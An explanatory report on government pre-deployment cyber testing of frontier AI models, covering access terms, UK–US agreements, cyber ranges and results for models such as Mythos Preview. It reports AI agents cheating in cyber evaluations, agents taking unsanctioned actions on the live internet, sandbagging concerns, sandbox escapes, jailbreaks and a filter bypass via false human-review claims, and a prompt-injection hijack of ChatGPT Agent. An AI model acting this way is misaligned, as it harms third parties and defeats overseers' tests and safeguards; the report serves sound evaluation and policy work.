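# Government access to frontier AI models for security testing, and the risk of relying on foreign governments' evaluations

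## What a government security test is and what access it needs

In government security testing, public bodies measure whether frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, could help someone do serious harm. To measure hacking ability, testers give a model a goal on a simulated computer network and record how far it gets. Testing before the developer releases the model is usually called pre-deployment testing.

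A few US companies own nearly all frontier models, and they mostly share them with governments voluntarily. A government that wants to run its own tests needs staff, computing power, test environments, secure facilities and access to the model. It can buy most of these, but access depends on the developer. Without access, it has to rely on what the developer or another government reports.

### The public bodies involved

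The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) help governments and companies protect their networks, so they want tests to produce advice they can pass on. In December 2026, after a British test of two OpenAI models, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch flaws within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. These agencies can also use the model itself to find flaws in the software they protect.

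AI testing institutes exist to measure AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science and technology department. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later took the name CAISSI. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its safeguards work is meant to inform government about the risks and help developers secure their systems. AISI does not license models. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science too new for a test to certify that a system is safe.

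The European Commission's AI Office regulates general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and, unlike AISI, can use legal powers to demand access. It has to decide whether a developer has met its legal duties, and the developer may dispute the decision. A ruling against a company may therefore need stronger evidence than a warning to network owners.

### How a cyber evaluation runs

Testers begin by defining the threat, including who is attacking, what they are after, and where a model would help them. AISI writes its prompts the way a beginner would if the worry is a beginner, and works harder to draw out the model's best performance if the worry is a well-funded group. The institute would also like to settle in advance which result should count as alarming, but this is hard in cybersecurity. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier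 Model Forum, the developers' industry body, the line between an advanced skill and a common one keeps moving because people keep finding new flaws and patching old ones.

The simplest test task is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the model must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable computer. A program can mark the answer by checking whether the string is correct. In spring 2026, AISI's suite had 95 such narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

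*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained why the institute was moving on from puzzles. Most run on a single operating system. Their networks are tiny and flat, with few false trails and almost never any monitoring that might catch an intruder, and the solutions to public challenges are already online. Puzzles also leave out the slow, dull exploration that makes up much of a real intrusion. Nobody would set that for human players, but it may be exactly where models get stuck.

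AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many machines, internal barriers and, in the better ones, defensive software. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Ranges are scarce, and Ghanem says this is because the people who can build good ones are busy defending real networks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for environments that also have active defenders.

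AISI's hardest range as of December 2026 is Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the goal.

A bare language model only produces text, so testers wrap it in software (a "scaffold") that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They also set a computing budget, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This budget can change the result. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. AISI had capped its harder puzzles at 50 million that spring, and the same cap here would have stopped at least half of the runs before they reached the goal. The computing was cheap, at a median of $168 a run or about $2,000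 for a dozen runs, but the range and the people who can build it are scarce.

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the run. Mathur reported in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, the older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model will always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty (0.78 to the twelfth power is roughly 0.05). The gap between the Astra models and Sol is too wide for luck to explain, but a small gap between two strong models on this many runs would be little evidence that one is better.

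Scoring a range takes more than matching a string. Testers count the steps that a model completed, compare it with people or earlier models, and read the record of what it did. They have to read the record to catch cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 post on its *Blog*. The Zero Energy result needs a different correction, because an error in the network's set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended.

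To save time, AISI designs the experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. After the test, the developer gets findings it can use to repair its safeguards. Within government, results go to national security partners, and the UK government also lists international counterparts among those informed. An agency such as the NCSC then turns the results into advice with caveats. Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that Zero Energy gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

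These tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out, but testers learn much less from a failure. The model may lack the skill, or it may have been held back by a small budget, a poor scaffold or a filter. Much of what testers ask of developers is meant to help rule out those other causes.

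### The dimensions of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of outside testers' access. It separates the depth of access to the model, the information provided with it, and the time allowed. Governments also negotiate over a few other points.

**Before or after release.** Anyone can test a public model within its usage limits, but a test after release comes too late to help a government judge whether the developer should release the model as it stands, or what defenders should fix first. Governments can test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without permission, but these give a delayed view of the frontier. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months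 earlier.

Released models refuse many hacking requests, and separate filters block others. If a model fails a task with these safeguards on, the tester may not know whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it. Testing with the safeguards off removes that doubt, which matters because safeguards can fail. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for getting past the best defended systems. But a test with the safeguards off does not show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, so AISI also asks for the release version and for switches for the individual safeguards.

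With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect and alter its internal workings. Grey-box access lies between the two, and may let testers train the model further on their own data or see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word.

Researchers have debated how much access an audit needs since at least 2024, when Casper, Ezell and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Testing through queries alone, known as black-box access, can miss a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger because no number of queries can cover everything a user might type. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that it carries less risk than deeper access and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in use.

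For hacking tests, the disagreement is mainly about models that fail. If a model breaks into the range, black-box access is enough to show that it can. If it fails, access to its internals becomes important, because a tester who sees only outputs has trouble telling a weak model from one that is deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). It is still uncertain how much this white-box access would help in practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evidence for it comes from openly available models, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed one.

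Most testing can run through a connection to the developer's servers, so the model's parameters (its weights) never leave them. But this sends the tester's questions to the company being examined, so AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. Without such a guarantee, a government cannot be sure that its tasks will be new to the next model, and an agency with classified knowledge of real attackers may decide not to use that knowledge in its tests. Testers working on the developer's premises can examine internal documents or model internals that the company will not send over a network.

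The length of the testing window limits what testers can find. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time to run existing tests, but finding out what a patient attacker could get from the model requires designing new tests, rerunning those that broke and building better tools. AISI allowed several weeks for this work in 2024. Long tasks need more time still. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so eleven runs back to back would take almost 20 calendar days, and testers can run them in parallel only if the developer permits enough use. With a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

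Testers need to be free to publish, because otherwise nobody else can judge how much weight their conclusions deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to non-public information is set by bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. AISI's account of Zero Energy disclosed the set-up error, the disabled safeguards and the absence of human defenders. A foreign agency can therefore give the headline result less weight, which it could not do if it had only a private assurance that the test had gone well or badly.

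Charnock and colleagues group their dimensions of access into three levels. The lowest gives testers black-box access, including to versions with fewer safeguards, along with limited information and at least 20 business days. The middle level adds grey-box access and more information, and the highest adds white-box access. They interpret the lowest level as the minimum under the EU code, though the code requires only "appropriate" access and could be read differently. By their standard, the week or less that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short to meet even the lowest level.

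### Testing access and defensive-use access

An agency can use a frontier model and still be unable to evaluate it. For example, a developer might let a national cybersecurity agency use its model to scan the agency's own software for flaws. This is defensive-use access, which Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives to selected organisations. Such access is clearly valuable, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges a rapid effort to patch the vulnerabilities that frontier models reveal.

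Using a model to scan software for flaws does not give the agency permission to measure what an attacker could do with the model. The terms may forbid it, and the filters may still be on. Even without these obstacles, the scan would be a poor measurement because nobody knows how many flaws the software contained, so the agency can't count the ones the model missed. The scan also includes no task of known difficulty and no comparison with an earlier model. It doesn't show whether the model could combine several flaws to cross a network, which is what a cyber range is used to test.

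Staff who use a model every day will still learn something about it. Ghanem recommends that specialists play with each new model because they notice things that no prepared test covers. But he treats what they notice as a reason to investigate further, which requires testing access.

### Why developers limit access

The most general risk is leaks. Testers learn where a model's safeguards are weak and sometimes how the company built the model, and those who work with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Deeper access adds the risk of theft. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and white-box access could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct the weights. A dishonest tester could also misuse a version without safeguards as a hacking tool that the public cannot get.

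The remaining reasons are money and time. Company staff have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the testing, and a long testing period can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that controlled connections, non-disclosure agreements and limits on who sees what would make most of these problems manageable. They base this largely on how other industries deal with auditors. AISI uses code names for companies and for each test, and restricts information to named staff who need it.

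Events in 2026 added a danger to that list that doesn't involve a dishonest tester. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The institute has since changed its security arrangements, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off. These actions give developers a concrete reason to be careful about who tests their models and where.

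AISI cannot overrule a company that reaches that conclusion. It has no legal power to compel developers to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

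## Voluntary testing agreements, 2023 to early 2026

Britain has depended on companies' goodwill since its first deal with them. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let a new government task force test their company's models before release. No other country had reached such an agreement, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced the agreement in June as a commitment to "early or priority access" for research and safety. Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies without settling what access would mean in practice.

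Officials first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite requests from others. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They came to believe that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them.

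The two sides also had to agree on logging, because some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests might adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. They compromised: the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers ask it about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argues that a model able to design advanced experiments for the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

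### The Bletchley Park commitments

Sunak tried to widen this arrangement at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies backed a plan to test the next generation of models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and France's Mistral. Sunak said those attending had given Britain "privileged access" to their technology, but UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding.

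The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the published text, is much vaguer than "privileged access" suggests. The participants recognise the importance of working together on testing and accept that developers and governments share responsibility for it. No company promises to give a particular government a particular model, and the text sets no deadline, procedure or penalty.

The text did set a rough rule for who should test what. Governments would arrange external evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. They would plan to share the results with countries where the models would be deployed, if they could do so safely and securely. US companies developed nearly all of these models, so the rule, read literally, would have left most of the testing to the US government and most other countries waiting for its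 results. Germany, France, Italy and the EU all endorsed the text. It preserved each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models deployed on its territory, but gave that government no right to test the models itself.

At the summit, Britain turned its task force into the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million of public money. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the US, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. The US set up its own institute in the Commerce Department at about the same time, after President Biden's executive order on AI. Its budget was roughly a tenth of the British institute's.

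### Slow hand-overs in 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI their latest models to test before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute a chance to test it first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

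Clegg's objection matters most for countries outside the US. A company that tests with one government can treat other governments' requests as duplication, and it will probably test with its home government first.

AISI answered in its *Fourth progress report* that May that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch and found no significant risks that were not already known. This may well be the test AISI mentioned, in which case its answer is consistent with Politico's account.

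It is harder to say whether the companies had broken a promise. The Bletchley text did not require them to hand over models, and nobody had published the terms agreed in Downing Street. Sunak may have described a loose understanding as something firmer, or the companies may have backed away from a real commitment once testing threatened to delay a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote in *Safety first?* that the voluntary agreements were fraying and that the institutes were testing "without teeth", conclusions that hold in either case.

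### The US agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which its parent body, the standards agency NIST, described in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a "framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with AISI.

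NIST announced the memoranda without publishing their text. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models counted as "major", how long before release the institute would get them, whether it could test them with the safeguards off, or whether it could publish findings over a company's objection. In its announcement, NIST mentioned no obligation to delay a release if a test found something alarming.

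It gives no exit terms either. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, either side could presumably have stopped cooperating without legal penalty, though the unpublished text may include terms on giving notice or handling information already shared.

Britain's position in this arrangement was even weaker. The announcement mentions AISI only as a partner in preparing feedback and gives it no access of its own. The two governments had signed a separate memorandum on joint testing that April, but AISI still needed each company's consent.

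### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes soon jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran separate tests and compared methods and results. Staff began with practice tasks, checked the records by hand for faults that might have held the model back, and corrected their prompts and environments before running the full set of tasks. They also ran older models through the same tasks for comparison.

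In the cyber tests, the US institute used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. AISI used 47, including 32 private tasks of its own, and graded them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its "apprentice" level means one to three years of professional work. In the o1 tests, each model had ten attempts at a task, and the task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Experts from two US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also read the records of o1's attempts.

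The main published figures are below, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Results published | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| US cyber challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK apprentice-level cyber tasks solved | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US AI-development score | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
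| UK software engineering tasks solved | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |

Neither model was a large advance in hacking ability. In the US tests, Claude's 2.5-point deficit was a difference of one challenge out of 40. OpenAI's o1 did better, solving three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved. In AISI's tests, however, it failed every attack-planning and attack-execution task at apprentice level or above. Only sixteen months later, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on a corporate network.

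In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute reported the most worrying result, that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. AISI could also routinely get past them. The o1 exercise did not include safeguard testing, and the version of o1 tested lacked some of the protections planned for release.

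The institutes acknowledged the limits of this work. Their technical report on Claude, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), warns readers not to take the results as a sign that the model is safe or suitable for release. That report and the o1 technical report (2024) refer only to a "limited period" of access and do not give the number of days. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools, so the testers had to build workarounds. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* cautions that a version better adapted to tools might perform better. In the o1 technical report, AISI wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities in the time it had.

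The reports also show how unstable such scores can be. AISI's apprentice-level score for the upgraded Claude was 36% in November and 46% in December, when the model served as a comparison for o1. On the US test of AI development, Claude scored 57% in November but no higher than 49% in December. Changes to the scaffold or the tasks could explain both shifts. The o1 report also gives two apprentice-level scores for o1, 46% in its summary and 36% in its results. Testers who ran the tasks themselves could have checked their records, but a foreign agency with only the published numbers would have had trouble resolving these discrepancies.

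Anthropic and OpenAI saw the findings before releasing their models. The public saw the Claude results four weeks after release and the o1 results two weeks after. AISI withheld its biology findings in both cases. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

At the start of 2025, AISI had not yet shown that its testing made models safer. TIME noted that AISI often did not publish its results or what companies had done about them, citing security and intellectual property.

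Better evidence came that September, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found and the company had fixed. OpenAI reported that the US institute, by then called CAISI, had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI combined them with an attack that takes over the agent through text it reads. An attacker could then have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

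Anthropic described how the British and American testers had got past early versions of the filters it was building to stop its models helping with weapons. One method was to insert text falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Another led the company to redesign the filter system, because patching that one flaw would not have been enough.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which cases to publish. Even so, the accounts are better evidence that the testing was useful than a benchmark score would be, because in each case the testers found a specific weakness and the developer changed something. The fixes also served the companies' own interest in a secure product. Neither account describes a test that delayed a release, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a government's findings threaten a company's schedule.

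By 2025 AISI had better access than Politico had described. It had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists tests that both CAISI and AISI ran on one developer's model that year, covering cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as safeguards. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks.

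Other testing periods were much shorter. AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 early in 2026, while CAISI had about a week with each. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled partly with AI, gives these figures and quotes the developers' reports. Agreements had made access more regular by then, but the companies still decided how long it lasted.

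### From safety to security

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British change came first, in February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute was already testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking, so the change probably made little difference to its cyber work. But it brought the institute closer to the security agencies, and the government set up a joint team from the institute and the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

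The American change went further. On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, which required developers to report the results of their own safety tests, though not to hand over their models. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main government contact for testing. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems, and it later evaluated Chinese models. Lutnick's department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

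This last duty is awkward for any government that relies on CAISI's results. A European regulator deciding whether to restrict an American model would be using evidence from a body instructed to oppose some European regulation, and would want to see the methods and records before relying on the conclusion. CAISI's tests may still be sound, and OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws suggests that CAISI's testers were good at finding problems.

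### The international network

Countries without such access could still cooperate on testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany had signed up to the Bletchley plan individually but takes part in the network only through the EU.

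Members of the network used their joint exercises mainly to learn how to test consistently. In the first, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and compared results on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, including on cybersecurity tasks. Members learned why two laboratories can get different scores from the same model, which helps any agency that has to interpret another's results, but they gained no way to test unreleased American models.

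The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute describes the network's purpose as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. Britain took over as coordinator, and Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director, said it would help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI" (UK government, 2025). CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025. Not all members saw the network as purely scientific. When NIST described CAISI's part in the network, it mentioned reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

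The network was still active in the second half of 2026. It had met again in Seoul, as the AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, and in July it published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which gives guidance on tests marked by software. The guidance is meant partly for organisations that are only starting to evaluate models, and it can help a new institute avoid some mistakes. But the network has not announced a scheme for sharing access to unreleased models, and a member would probably need the developer's permission before passing its own access on. Under the Bletchley plan, governments would share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, but each government still decided whether to do so.

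### The position in early 2026

In early 2026 Britain and the US were the only governments with well-documented standing access to several leading developers' models before release. The US had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Britain had arrangements with at least four companies. The exact models covered are not publicly known. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited commercial and security sensitivities and replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models it is testing or can access (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

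Neither the US nor Britain could compel developers to hand over models, and Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, found no rulebook requiring it. Labour had promised during the Bletchley summit to make companies submit new models for independent testing before release, but after more than a year in government it had not passed such a law. Irving had already told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

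## April 2026: Britain tests Claude Mythos Preview and European agencies cannot

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. AISI's good relations with the companies helped it get access, and it tested the model before deployment. Germany's BSI had talks with Anthropic but could not use the model, and the other European cybersecurity agencies seem to have had even less contact with the company.

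### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Part of the news had already leaked when Anthropic misconfigured its publishing system and exposed a draft blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, the company warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic published its official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April. The company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three cases that the software's maintainers had since patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was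 in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

The Linux case comes closest to what worried Anthropic. A defender needs to find and fix a flaw, while an attacker has to turn it into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic's main concern in internal testing was that the model could also turn flaws into working attacks and link several attacks into a complete chain. They named this ability as one of the main reasons for the narrow release.

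Anthropic also lacked safeguards that it trusted to block the most dangerous requests. It planned to test new ones on a less capable Opus model and hoped eventually to offer Mythos-class models widely. It expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, so it wanted the organisations that maintain important software to get a head start.

No rule required Anthropic to make this decision. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, says in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A developer with a similar policy but a different view of the risk could therefore have released a similar model to everyone.

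Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

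These partners had defensive-use access, which was restricted to cybersecurity work. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three kinds of activity, ranging from prohibited uses such as computer worms to usually harmless ones such as searching for vulnerabilities. It did not block flagged activity, because legitimate defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. For a general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the riskier ones. The partners therefore had a more permissive version than the public would have had, which helps explain why Anthropic chose them carefully.

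Critics called the restricted release a marketing ploy to make the technology seem indispensable, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The research group Epoch AI recorded another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so an outside measurement was valuable, and AISI published one six days after the announcement.

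### AISI's results in April and May

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran. The first used AISI's set of capture-the-flag puzzles. On the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

The second kind used cyber ranges. On the 32-step range The Last Ones, Mythos Preview went from reconnaissance to full control of the network in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have done better with a higher limit.

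The model could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the test gave little information about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

The ranges were also easier to attack than many real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked much of the defensive software that companies use, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview, once inside a network, could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

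Anthropic published very similar findings from unnamed outside testers, who used an early snapshot of the model. They also tested whether it could escape from sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which people run software they don't trust. The model was very good at escaping from sandboxes with known flaws or bad settings, but it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

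AISI later received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A government reassured by the April failure on Cooling Tower would have been relying on an outdated result within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed.

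The May post also compared Mythos Preview with a longer trend. AISI estimates how long its puzzles would take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, but AISI had no puzzles hard enough to measure by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens.

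### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts, three of them successful, are a small sample. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts don't affect each other, the standard "exact" 95% interval excludes the values of p that would make three successes very surprising.

The lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

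1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 − 45p²(1 − p)^8 = 0.025

The three subtracted terms are the chances of getting no successes, one success and two successes. Solving for p gives about 7%. The upper end, about 65%, is the value of p at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. So the April result is consistent with a model that usually fails at this attack or one that succeeds about two times in three. For the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10, the same calculation gives about 26% to 88%.

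The two intervals overlap a lot. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The rise from three to six successes alone is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

Even the low end of the interval is alarming for a security agency, though. An attacker with a 7% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. That assumes nobody notices the failed attempts, which was true on AISI's range but would not be on a well-monitored network. The lack of defenders on the range therefore probably matters more to a foreign government than the small number of runs.

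### What a government could learn by reading the results

An agency in Paris or Madrid could read AISI's post as soon as a British company could. It could conclude that at least one existing model was able to carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, and that the advice to organisations was urgent. AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. A government can repeat that advice without access to any model, and the advice would be good even if the true success rate were at the bottom of the interval.

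The agency could also read Anthropic's own figures. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Mythos Preview also far outperformed earlier models in a test of turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. But Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and some other protections for this test, and almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. The test therefore does not show that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary, fully protected browser.

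A national agency could not use the published results to answer other questions that matter more to it. AISI's post doesn't show how the model would perform against the defensive software that its government's ministries use. It contains no test of how well Anthropic's safeguards would stop a malicious user. It gives averages across runs, so a reader can't examine why a particular attempt failed. The reader also can't be sure that AISI tested the version the Glasswing partners were using.

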